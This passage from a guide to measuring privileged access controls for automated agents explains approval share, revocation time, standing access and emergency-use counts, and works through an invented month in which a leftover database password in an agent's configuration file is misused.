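Emergency uses      =  times anyone used emergency access in the month
```

The total number of privilege changes has to come from the target systems. The approval service has no record of changes that bypassed it, so the share of changes that went through it, if calculated from its records alone, could be 100% even if people bypassed it every day.

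Revocation time runs until existing access has stopped and the broker is refusing new requests, which may be long after an administrator clicks "revoke". Companies with few real alarms can measure revocation time in drills.

For the standing share, one permission available for one hour counts as one hour of access. Access the agent can get automatically counts even while the agent holds no token.

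Emergency uses are usually too few to show a trend. If a company averages two a month and they occur independently, about one month in seven will have none by chance, and about one in nineteen will have five or more. Reading the review of each use is more informative than comparing the totals.

The following figures are invented, for a company with many agents over a 30-day month:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
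|---|---|---|
| Two-approver share | 49 of 50 changes | 98% |
| Mean revocation time | 19 alarms and drills at 2 minutes, one alarm at 62 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Standing share | 361 of 18,050 hours | 2% |
| Emergency uses | Two, both reviewed the next working day | 2 |

These results look good, and the mean revocation time fits AWS's goal of minutes, but one incident accounts for the missing approval, the slow revocation and all the standing access. At midnight at the end of the 15th, somebody used the old database password from the maintenance agent's configuration file to let an outside account read the orders table. The log comparison raised an alarm at once. Staff stopped the agent's tokens within two minutes but took another hour to find the password and disable both it and the new account.

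During those 62 minutes, an intruder sending ten requests a second could have made 37,200 requests, enough to copy many customers' orders. The password had also been usable for the previous 15 days. If the company had counted only changes in the approval service, it would have reported 49 out of 49.

The monthly report should describe every unapproved change and give the longest revocation time as well as the mean. It should also name each standing permission, because full control over the orders database for 361 hours is far more dangerous than read access to one service's logs for the same time.
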